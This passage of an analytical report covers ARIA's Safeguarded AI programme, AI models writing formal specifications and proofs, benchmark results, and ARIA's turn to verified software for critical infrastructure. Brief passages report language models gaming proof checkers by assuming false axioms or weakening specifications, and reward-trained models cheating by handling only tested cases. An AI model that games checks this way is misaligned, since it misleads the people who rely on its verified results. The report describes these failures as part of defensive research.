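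ARIA cancelled that second phase when it turned to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The nine projects could therefore show whether companies had suitable problems and data, but most would not test the modelling language or the proof checker, neither of which was finished.

### HASH and the supply of medicines

HASH leads the best-documented of the nine projects, which deals with supply chains for medicines. The work matters because many newer drugs contain living cells or large biological molecules, which spoil easily and are hard to replace. Some treatments use a patient's own cells, so suppliers cannot stockpile them.

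HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the company's work in 2025. HASH held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It also built a library of supply-chain processes and, with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams, translated them into mathematical models. Because companies guard their data, HASH generated realistic artificial data to develop prototypes.

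The project uses Petri nets. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* points out that researchers have spent decades developing ways to derive these nets from a company's records and to verify them. Petri nets suit supply chains well. For example, a batch of medicine might wait in quarantine until an inspector is free and the test results have arrived. A Petri net can represent all three conditions, and a reachability check can show whether any sequence of events lets the batch leave without an inspection.

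The professionals described similar problems everywhere. Staff copy information between systems by hand and use spreadsheets for what the systems don't cover. The reasons for a decision often exist only in an expert's memory. Planners routinely correct their software because they know, for instance, that its forecasts run too high in one country or that the pandemic distorted its data.

Their attitudes to AI varied much more. Some companies wanted supply chains that respond to trouble with hardly any human involvement, while others used AI only to write up meetings. Many people wanted to approve and edit an AI system's decisions before they took effect. Even when a system made few errors, users often repeated its analysis by hand because they couldn't see how it had reached its answer. A proof that a decision meets a specification wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because it doesn't explain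 why the system preferred that decision to another safe one. A model that planners can read and change might help more.

HASH describes six possible uses, from managing suppliers to planning factories ten years ahead. In one, an AI system would monitor the temperature of medicines in transit, many of which must stay between 2°C and 8°C. If a shipment seemed likely to get too warm, the system could reroute it or pause the journey to cool it. The world model would include the weather along each route, the available alternatives, how fast the medicine degrades and whether the company could replace it.

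The safety requirements for these uses are still informal, and some would be hard to make precise. HASH wants the temperature system to always detect a shipment that gets too warm. No proof about the AI controller can guarantee this if a sensor fails, so a usable specification would need to limit the probability of a missed warning and state its assumptions about the sensors. The factory-planning requirements mistakenly omit the word "no", so read literally they require significant investment in supply that nobody needs. A verifier would enforce that literal meaning, even though the intended one is obvious to a human reader.

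HASH sets out a route to full use in six stages:

1. Bring the company's data together.
2. Write down how people make decisions.
3. Build tools that monitor operations.
4. Add predictions of future problems.
5. Let an AI system recommend actions, and simulate their consequences.
6. Allow it to take suitable actions by itself.

HASH says the early stages are valuable in their own right. That is probably true, but many companies sell data integration, monitoring and forecasting without formal methods, so success at these stages would be weak evidence that the mathematics is useful. The case for a formal model is strongest from the fifth stage, where a company could test a decision on thousands of simulated situations before carrying it out, although even that needs a good simulator more than a proof.

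HASH had planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview from June, the company's leaders said that pilots were under way. They had found that business data are often messy or omit the most important decisions, and that a process that appears to have 10 steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches. They gave no figures for errors avoided, time saved or medicines delivered. The large sums in HASH's earlier account are outside estimates of what whole industries lose or could gain. For example, spoilage from temperature changes is estimated to cost the drug industry more than $35 billion a year, but this figure does not measure how much spoilage the software could prevent.

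A convincing trial would compare the new system's recommendations with those of a company's own planners on the same shipments, and count how many medicines spoiled or arrived late. HASH offers its platform free to pilot partners, which makes it easier for them to take part. If they pay to keep using it afterwards, that will be better evidence of its value to them than their joining a free pilot.

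### Tools for modellers who need no proof

CatColab is the clearest candidate. A scientist can already use it to draw a process, see the equations and run two kinds of simulation without knowing any category theory. Petrinaut offers something similar for business processes. Other software has long been able to simulate epidemics and Petri nets, so both tools need another advantage. CatColab's advantage is that people can reuse each other's models and see exactly how the parts connect, which should matter most to a group whose members each understand one part of a system. The announcements of versions 0.4 and 0.5 include no comparison with existing tools on speed or accuracy, so this advantage is still only a reasonable expectation.

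The type checker for data may attract more users, because far more people clean up tables than write formal models. HASH's process library and artificial data could also help researchers who have no access to a drug company's records, if HASH lets them use both. The proof-checking database offers the least to modellers who don't want proofs, although version control that takes account of a model's structure would be useful by itself.

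### Who will maintain the tools after 2027

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, which was to take over the platform's code. Ammann now lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the programme's open questions. The platform teams must release their code under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so anyone may copy, change or sell it. The licences keep the code available after the grants end, but they don't fund its maintenance.

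A bug in CatColab's text editor could corrupt a saved document so badly that nobody could open it. The cause was in software from outside the project, and fixing it required help from Ink & Switch, which develops Automerge, the system that stores CatColab's documents. Without a funded team to fix the bug, users might have lost access to their models.

The tools most likely to survive are those their makers need for other reasons. Ink & Switch uses Patchwork in its daily work and has sponsors besides ARIA. HASH is a business with investors, and its database supports the product it sells. The Topos Institute offers paid consulting on CatColab, and in November 2026 it was advertising for software engineers in Oxford. HASH's investors could still lose interest in the parts that don't earn money, and consulting brings in enough money only if clients want models.

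The shared back end is in a weaker position because its main purpose is to connect the work of teams that ARIA brought together. It would need an owner with a budget, and preferably at least one outside organisation relying on it before the end of 2027. ARIA could help by choosing the owner early and paying for a few years of maintenance, which would cost far less than rebuilding the software.

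## 2024 to 2026: AI systems that write specifications and proofs

ARIA cancelled the strand that was to build AI models for finding proofs, but general-purpose models have since become able to do much of that work. By October 2026, commercially available language models were proving short programs correct for about a dollar per proof. They are less reliable at writing specifications, where mistakes are also harder to catch.

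### Three tasks with very different success rates

Announcements of AI-verified software often run together three tasks:

1. turning what somebody wants into a formal specification
2. writing code that should meet the specification
3. proving that it does

VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, separately scores the code, specifications and proofs that AI models write for about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. Its makers tested ten models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 92% for code, 48% for specifications and 14% for proofs on a single attempt. It managed all three on only 5% of the problems.

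Mistakes in proofs or code waste only time and money, because a checker rejects a bad proof, and code that breaks its specification has no valid proof. Mistakes in the specification are more serious because they can pass every later check.

Coding and proving are also hard to separate, because some correct programs are much easier to prove correct than others. The agent in *P³* (2026) therefore plans a program's invariants and lemmas together with its code, instead of looking for a proof after the code is finished.

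### From an error message to a repair

Sorting a list of numbers shows how an AI system repairs a failed proof. The specification has two parts:

- for any positions i < j in the final list a, a[i] ≤ a[j]
- the final list contains the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times

Without the second part, a program that replaced every number with 0 would pass.

Suppose a language model writes the program in Dafny. On each pass through its loop, the program finds the smallest number from position k onwards, swaps it into position k and adds 1 to k, counting positions from 0. Dafny can't prove anything about this loop without invariants, so the model supplies some, including that the first k numbers are in order. Dafny rejects the attempt with the message "this invariant could not be proved to be maintained by the loop".

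The code is correct, but the invariants are too weak. Dafny checks every state they allow, including the list 5, 2, 9 with k = 1, where the sorted part is just the first number. The next pass would pick 2 as the smaller of 2 and 9 and leave it after the 5, so the first two numbers would be out of order. The real program never reaches this state, because its first pass would have moved the 2 to the front, but the invariants don't rule it out. Given the error message, the model adds the missing invariant that no number in the sorted part is larger than any number after it, and the proof succeeds.

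Proof assistants can return more detail. Kan, Kan and Ertel built a system that, after each failure, gives the language model the line that failed, the error message and the statement still to be proved. If a proof of "Q and P" from "P and Q" wrongly uses P to prove Q, the system identifies that line and reports that Q still has to be proved.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, which prompts a language model to write Java code, extracts formal models from the code and checks them with three verifiers. It turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt. They tested it on published designs for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety controller and a robot that looks for gas leaks. All 15 runs with verifier feedback produced code that passed every check. None of 30 single attempts did, and neither did any run in which the language model received only compiler errors.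 The proofs are about the extracted models, so they apply to the code only if the extraction software is correct.

A language model can also get past a checker without proving what was asked, for example by assuming something false, from which anything follows, or by weakening the specification. Developers therefore add further rules. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one they set and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so each extra one has to be trusted.

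Rules about which axioms a proof may use can change an agent's score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 100 software tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 once the researchers excluded proofs with disallowed axioms. The score also depended on the coding tool that ran the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest effort setting, the agent solved 100 tasks with one tool and 67 with another.

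### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of AI systems writing code and proofs together. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating code and its proof from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description in English. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny and 2,334 for Verus, which checks Rust programs. Eight of the 13 authors are at the Beneficial AI Foundation, a provable-safety organisation, and the other five, including Tegmark, are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

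One task, for example, asks for a function that takes two lists of bits and returns a third, whose value as a binary number is the sum of the other two. The researchers made the tasks as follows:

1. They collected problems from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the manuals of mathematical software.
2. They deleted any existing code and proofs. Where a problem had no formal specification, a language model wrote one.
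3. A language model translated specifications between the three languages and tried again when the result didn't compile.
4. A language model compared the translations with the originals, the researchers inspected a random sample by hand, and software flagged near-duplicates and other defects.

After these checks, 10,868 tasks remained. Nine AI models each had five attempts at each task, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers, and received the error messages after each failed attempt.

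The published success rates are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, where a task counts as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved 68% of tasks in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. The Lean rates exclude 4,006 tasks from one source whose weak specifications allow trivial solutions. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals quotes the three published rates as what off-the-shelf models can do, which is fair for the nine models together, but a developer using only one of them would have solved fewer tasks.

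Bursuc and colleagues suggest reasons for the gaps between languages. Dafny automates more of the proof than Lean and uses idealised numbers, while Verus must handle numbers that overflow. The models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics, and in this experiment they saw the state of a Lean proof only a few times per task. The models wrote code easily in all three languages but struggled with the proofs.

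The researchers also examined some of the successful solutions by hand. The specification was too weak in about 9% of them, and the translation was poor in another 15%. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them did not prove what the researchers had intended.

### Scores since September 2025

These results are now badly out of date.

| Date | Task | Model and method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
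| June 2024 | DafnyBench: proofs for 782 existing Dafny programs | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| September 2025 | The same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% |
| September 2025 | Vericoding, 2,361 Lean tasks | GPT-5, mostly five attempts | 18% |
| May 2026 | Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | GPT-5.4 as an agent, up to 50 calls | 95% |
| May 2026 | VeriContest, proofs in Verus | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 14% |
| October 2026 | VeriContest, proofs in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, up to 40 official checks | 100% |

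In January 2026, *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* found that language models were still not very good at Lean proofs without extra help. The 95% score comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised. Yao first repeated part of the vericoding experiment using newer models with extended reasoning switched off, and found little improvement among the leading American ones. Scores rose sharply when the models could work as agents and search Lean's library of mathematics, and kept rising with the number of calls. Much of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from giving models more chances to look things up and correct their mistakes.

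Serbanuta and colleagues tested Rust-Prover, a tool made by their employer, Asymptotic, on the VeriContest benchmark. Rust-Prover translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, where each specification becomes one or more theorems. A language model then writes the proofs. In one problem, the program must reverse the digits of a number and return 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. Given 1234, the program has 12 left to process after two steps and has built up 43. The key invariant is that applying the specification's definition of reversal from this point still gives the right answer, 4321. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes, without seeing the benchmark's own proof.

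The model proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792, with three agents working at once. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% of the proofs passed on their first official check. The hardest class of problems took about three and a half times as long as the easiest.

Cheaper models can prove most of the theorems. On a sample of ten, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each. The company also reran the whole benchmark, trying GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, on each theorem first. Luna proved 1,146 theorems, Opus 5.5 proved the other 179, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

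The increase from 14% to 100% reflects a newer model, repeated attempts and a change of language. Asymptotic has an interest in crediting Lean because its product depends on it, but its own results suggest that Lean mattered less than the model. It also tested Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, using the benchmark's original Verus procedure, and the model failed on only one. Neither benchmark can show how models cope with large systems, because VeriContest consists of competition puzzles and most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

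### A compression library in Lean

The port of zlib, a C library for compressing data, was a larger job. Many browsers, operating systems and other programs contain zlib. Kim Morrison ran the experiment in early 2026 at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Morrison used Claude without any special training or tools for theorem proving. De Moura, Lean's creator, describes four steps in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026):

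1. Claude wrote a readable version of the library in Lean.
2. That version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved the main properties.
4. It began a faster version, along with a proof that the two versions behave identically. This step was unfinished in February.

The central theorem says that, for every compression level ℓ and every input d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte),

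decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

The size limit exists because Claude's proof needed an upper bound on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough to finish the argument. Compression itself doesn't require the limit, and De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. By contrast, formally specifying zlib's core compression format by hand in Rocq was demanding enough to form part of a doctoral thesis (Senjak, 2018).

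The theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so the evidence that the Lean port produces zlib's format comes mainly from the tests. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a researcher later tested the port with random inputs and found two bugs, both outside the proved code.

Morrison works for Lean's developers, so an independent trial is useful. In July 2026 an engineer wrote a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, partly to learn Lean. Zstandard's decoder moves between numbered states, each standing for a symbol, and a fast decoder relies on the table of states being exactly right. One requirement is that, for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads to that next state. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), several language models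 proved this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

The models had to change the engineer's code first, because its style made proofs difficult. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. The engineer also tried to replace slow Lean functions with fast machine code and prove the two equivalent, but neither the engineer nor the models could do this for anything beyond tiny functions. An individual programmer can therefore now get strong proofs with little effort, but making the verified program fast may still take expert work.

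### 4,257 lemmas of the Iris framework

Iris is a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Researchers have used it to prove that core parts of Rust are safe. Its proofs are difficult because they have to cover every order in which a program's parts might act, and an expert can spend days on a single lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove larger ones.

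In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Aria, a system unrelated to the UK funding agency. They deleted the proof of every fully proved lemma in Iris's four core modules, keeping the statements. Claude Opus 4.7 then had to prove each lemma again without access to the internet or earlier versions of the files. It could revise a failed proof up to 30 times.

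Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt and needed at most 28 revisions for any one. The slowest took 4.7 hours. Most of the engineering went into the surrounding software, which blocked any edit that left a gap in a proof, stopped any proof step that ran for more than five minutes, and confirmed that no lemma had disappeared or changed.

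Earlier systems told the language model how to build a proof, for instance by having it choose one step at a time. They proved about 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted in easier collections. On reglang, a library about patterns in text, they proved only about one theorem in eight, while Aria proved all 318.

Opus 4.7 may well have seen Iris during training, since the framework has been public since 2015. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris that had no Lean proofs, and it proved them all in under two hours. Rocq proofs of the same material already existed, so the model could have learned from them and adapted them. But translating those proofs is still nontrivial, and given the combined evidence, simple recall is unlikely to explain the whole result.

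A more important limit is that people had already done the design. Iris's developers chose the definitions, decided which facts were worth proving and divided the work into thousands of manageable statements. That division matters, as Aria's first-attempt success rate was 90% in the Lean version, which has 72 small lemmas, and 76% in the Rocq version, which states the same material as 49 larger ones. Someone verifying a new operating system would first need such statements, and this experiment did not test whether an AI system can invent them.

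Kan and colleagues also tried Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, on 40 lemmas with short proofs. It proved all of them but took about seven times as long as Opus. It often failed on lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines of proof, even after 30 revisions.

### Proofs of unsolved mathematical problems

Mathematics is a better measure of progress in proof-finding than software benchmarks, because its problems can be much harder. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system trained specially for Lean, helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By February 2026 one mathematician working with an AI agent had taken three weeks to write a 25,000-line Lean formalisation of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. De Moura says the previous formalisation took dozens of people more than a year.

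AI laboratories have since moved on to unsolved problems. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, an interview with de Moura, mentions ten such advances that OpenAI released together. It also describes Lean's role in checking the very long proofs that AI systems now produce. A checker matters more as proofs get longer, since few people have the time or knowledge to read them.

These results make it hard to argue that verifying ordinary software requires proofs too deep for AI to find. They are weaker evidence about whole systems. A famous conjecture usually has a short statement built from definitions that many mathematicians have examined, whereas the specification of a hospital's record system would be long, change every few months and might have only a handful of readers.

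### Judging a translation from English

Autoformalization has no equivalent of the proof checker. The source text is informal, so no program can prove that the formal translation means the same thing. Researchers use several partial tests instead.

The VeriContest benchmark tests a proposed specification on examples. The specification must accept every correct pair of input and output and reject deliberately corrupted pairs. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject 1, 2, 2. A specification that requires only that the numbers be in order accepts both, and so fails the test. GPT-5.5 passed on 48% of problems at the first attempt. The test is objective and easy to run, but it can find only the mistakes that its examples reveal.

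Running the finished program can also reveal errors in its specification. *AxDafny* (2026) generates verified Dafny code for difficult programming problems, converts it to Python and runs the original problems' tests on it. If a program has a valid proof but fails the tests, the most likely cause is a faulty specification.

Microsoft Research's *Trusted AI assisted programming* lists several ways to involve the user or a verifier. TiCoder, for example, uses tests interactively to work out what a programmer wants. Another project checks specifications with a program verifier, which can check many inputs at once. The group has also generated verified code for reading data from the documents that define internet formats, which are a good starting point because they are already fairly precise.

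De Moura suggests avoiding much of the problem by using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one. Most programmers can read a simple sorting program more easily than a logical formula, and a proof can then show that the fast version always gives the same result. This works for sorting or compression, where somebody can write the simple version, but it doesn't help with requirements such as fairness or patient safety.

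Rust-Prover shows how much checking a translation needs even when it starts from formal specifications in Verus, which are far easier to translate than English. Ordinary software translated 768 of the 1,007 specifications and AI agents wrote the other 239. The benchmark's examples confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. An AI agent reviewed another 169 one by one, and the company checked two unusual cases separately. The company reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178, which seems to leave 138 that neither the examples nor an individual review covered. The company found no errors, and most of the specifications are probably right, but it has weaker evidence for them than for the proofs.

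Atlas Computing had planned from early on to work on this part of the problem. It raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs, and developed a roadmap with the Topos Institute. The talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), on the website of the mathematician Shaowei Lin, argues that AI could make formal verification common enough to favour defenders over attackers. It recommends building code through steps that each preserve correctness, rather than having a language model write it token by token and checking it afterwards. In 2025 Lin, Miyazono and Daniel Windham followed it with a report for Atlas Computing, *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*.

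The title covers the same three tasks that VeriContest measures. General models have since removed much of the case for specialised tools in the last two tasks. They write code token by token and then repair it, which is the method the talk advised against. Atlas's emphasis on specifications has held up better. The talk's demonstrations were simple and used unmodified language models, so they showed what such a toolchain might do but did not test it on real software.

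### Who built the tools

The provable-safety programmes produced a useful benchmark and some early plans, but others built most of the systems that now write proofs. AI companies trained the language models for general use. Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its developers keep making proofs shorter and easier to find. The Lean FRO (2026) compares Lean's automated proof steps to moves in a game, and argues that more powerful moves also make AI provers more powerful.

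Several companies sell or develop more specialised tools. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two of them, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, to verify cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. *ATLAS* (2025), which is unrelated to Atlas Computing, describes a system from Amazon and the University of Cambridge that generated 2,700 verified Dafny programs for training AI models. Galois, which wrote much of the HACMS software, describes in *High Voltage* a project with the start-up Math, Inc. to verify old C code in critical infrastructure. The research institute RAND funds the project through its centre for AI and security. The project aims to cut the work from person-years to person-days but has no reported results yet.

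| Work | Who built it | From a provable-safety programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT | Yes |
| Yao's tests of AI agents in Lean | MIT, under Tegmark | Yes |
| Specification roadmap and toolchain | Atlas Computing, at first with the Topos Institute | Yes |
| zlib port | Lean FRO, with Anthropic's Claude | No |
| Aria | Singapore Management University and the Barkhausen Institut, with Claude | No |
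| Rust-Prover | Asymptotic, with Claude and GPT models | No |
| FORGE | Universities in Britain, China and Denmark | No |
| Aristotle and Aleph | Harmonic and Logical Intelligence | No |
| ATLAS training data | Amazon and the University of Cambridge | No |

None of the proof-writing systems in the table came from ARIA. If ARIA had gone ahead with its £18 million award, the organisation it chose would have had to compete with general models whose results on Lean tasks went from poor to nearly perfect in about a year. That organisation might still have done something those models don't, such as training for ARIA's own modelling language or for certificates of random systems, neither of which appears in these benchmarks. For ordinary software, a specialised prover would probably have been obsolete before the programme ended.

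ARIA has drawn a similar conclusion. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann cites the vericoding results and the zlib port, and invites teams to verify critical software with whatever AI systems they can get.

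## November 2025 to December 2026: ARIA turns to verified software for critical infrastructure

ARIA had planned to pay for AI systems that could write proofs. By autumn 2025 its programme director expected AI companies to supply them anyway, and by May 2026 the agency had refocused Safeguarded AI on verification tools and software that can withstand cyberattacks. Verified software, once an expected side benefit, became the main thing ARIA wanted to demonstrate. The plan for persuading AI developers to accept gatekeepers largely disappeared.

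### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand

ARIA had set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for bids for the £18 million machine-learning award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject every bid. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The deadline was close at the time, so ARIA probably made the decision about two months before the interview appeared.

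His reason was the speed of general AI progress. In tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, the last four or five leading models had all done better than he expected. He thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon appear without its help.

For ordinary software, he was right within a year. Besides the results on Lean and Rust programs, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is closer to what the processor runs than the source code is. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the machine-learning strand was also supposed to train controllers for systems such as power grids, in a form suited to proof. Success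 with software libraries is weak evidence that general models can do that.

Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools. A model that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases. A proof checker is much harder to cheat. ARIA therefore planned to release its tools openly, with examples such as a verified firewall, as training material. This would give the companies a reason to teach their models ARIA's modelling language, which the cancelled strand was meant to do. But the companies already have Lean, with its large library of mathematics, so ARIA's tools would have to offer something that Lean doesn't.

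### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of its applications strand, which would have tested AI controllers in fields such as energy and transport. On its programme page, ARIA gives a reason that Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview. The strand was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. People can ask a general chat model for help with anything, including a cyberattack. Under ARIA's plan, customers would instead get a product built for one purpose, such as controlling a power grid, with a quantitative safety guarantee.

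A safer product would reduce the risk most if developers kept their most dangerous models from the public. ARIA had thought this possible, but by early 2026 it considered this disproved. A safer product is still useful when riskier ones are on sale, but it doesn't prevent people from getting access to the dangerous abilities.

Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as programme director. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme on hacking-resistant vehicles, became ARIA's chief executive.

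Ammann published the new thesis in May 2026. She attributed the change to AI progressing faster than ARIA had expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on what she calls societal resilience, society's ability to withstand the harm that AI might do or help people do.

She wants to solve the problem that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. One of her examples is Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics programs by itself, a job that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants verification to cover more kinds of system, including ones that depend on chance, physics or neural networks. She also wants it to move closer to real use, from isolated lemmas to whole codebases that people keep updating and attackers keep probing.

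Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and Ammann sees unusually good prospects for progress. Dalrymple also said in November that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. Work on energy, transport and supply chains is still planned for later, and Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another competition for applications in 2027.

### What happened to the original safety case

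ARIA says that it still believes in the programme's vision, and much of the technical plan has survived. Ammann's thesis keeps the backup controllers and the specifications that compare an AI system's actions with doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes the theory teams' language as what people will later use to verify AI systems, although part of that description seems to date from the original plan.

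On this view, ARIA kept the products most likely to be useful and stopped paying for one that others would build. Dalrymple had always said that the programme could succeed even if only some of its parts did. Verified software for critical infrastructure was one of the intermediate results that advocates of guaranteed safe AI expected.

A critic could reply that ARIA has abandoned its explanation of how the programme would make advanced AI safe. In the 2024 plan, guarantees mattered because they might persuade competing developers to use their strongest systems only behind gatekeepers. Verified software doesn't restrict what those developers build or release. It can protect a water company from hackers who use AI, but it can't prevent an AI system from deceiving its owners or helping someone make a biological weapon.

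The critic is right about the safety case. The original aim survives only as a hope for what Ammann calls "discursive impact", meaning that working examples might change what AI researchers, engineers and standards bodies believe is achievable. This could eventually make an agreement on gatekeepers easier to reach, but the cybersecurity work would be worth doing even without one.

ARIA may still have made the right choice. Dalrymple's original plan was supposed to make the world safe enough within 15 years, but by November 2025 he expected AI to transform society sooner than he once had. If he is right, the remaining money may be better spent on software that a water company can install in 2027 than on preparing for an agreement that few governments or companies seem ready to make.

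The new plan still depends partly on how well AI systems behave. Ammann wants AI agents to help people write models and specifications, and an agent that subtly misled them could do damage that no proof checker would catch. One of her open questions is whether ARIA should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Can proof stop attacks over a network?

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals rests on a claim about "pure cyber" attacks, in which the attacker can only send data to a computer over a network or an internal connection. The argument has four steps:

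1. Such an attack has to work through the behaviour of code running on hardware.
2. It succeeds by finding an input, or a series of interactions, that puts the system into a state its designers did not intend.
3. Engineers can specify which behaviours are acceptable and prove that the system never departs from them.
4. After that, there is no attack of this kind left to find, however capable the attacker's AI.

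The claim doesn't cover attackers who trick staff, corrupt a supplier's software, exploit wrong settings or measure a device's physical emissions.

If the argument is right, attackers' present advantage comes from how people build software and is not inevitable. Defenders have to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. AI has made those openings much easier to find. ARIA's examples include 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it.

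Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws. In her letter to SoTA Letters, Ammann supports this but doesn't think it will be enough. Better bug-finding tools help attackers and defenders about equally, she argues, but defenders also have to install each fix on old systems that can rarely be shut down. Each fix also removes only one flaw, and nobody knows how many are left. Her argument is strongest for the old equipment in power stations and waterworks, which may wait months for an update, and weaker for new software, because developers can search their code before release, when attackers may not yet have access to it.

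The third step of ARIA's argument is the difficult one, because an attacker can exploit any layer of a computer. ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to compiled code, the processor's instructions and eventually the chip's design. Each layer the proofs cover leaves less of the system to be trusted without proof. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries are a step in this direction. But manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and the ambiguities become apparent only when two processors behave differently.

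ARIA estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It starts from a European Commission figure of £5 trillion for the cost of cybercrime in 2020 and estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The result is a better measure of the size of the problem than of the benefit of solving it, because many attackers who could no longer break in over a network would try to deceive an employee instead, and the world would have to replace an enormous amount of software before the losses disappeared. But even a thousandth of the estimate would be a billion pounds a year, about 17 times the programme's entire budget.

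### A verified firewall

In the November interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall would protect a connection between two fixed points, such as a control room and a pumping station.

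Dalrymple didn't specify what the firewall would check, but the water tank can show what such a specification might contain. Suppose a control room sends commands over the internet to the controller that opens and closes the tank's drain. A firewall sits in front of the controller and receives every message first. For any message b, after any sequence of earlier messages, its specification might require that:

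- if the firewall passes on a command c, then b has a valid signature from the control room, has not arrived before, and is a correctly formed message for c
- if b meets all those conditions, the firewall passes on c

Without the requirement to pass on valid messages, a firewall that blocked everything would satisfy the specification.

This firewall would block forged commands to close the drain, as well as genuine commands that an attacker had recorded and sent again during a storm. Perhaps most usefully, it would discard malformed messages designed to crash the drain controller or take it over. The controller may run 20-year-old software full of flaws, but an attacker on the internet could no longer send it the messages that exploit them. The company could keep the controller, whereas moving to a verified kernel such as seL4 might require replacing it.

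The firewall would still pass on a harmful command from someone who had stolen the control room's signing key. A stricter version could also read the water level and block any command to close the drain when the level is 9 or higher. Its designers would then need a model of how the tank fills, and the firewall would more closely resemble the gatekeeper from ARIA's original plan. A company could start with a firewall that checks only who sent a message, and add rules about the physical system once it had a model it trusted.

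The call doesn't require anyone to build this firewall, but it states a particular interest in parts that fit onto existing infrastructure, such as network boundaries and remote access.

### Six weeks to build, one week to attack

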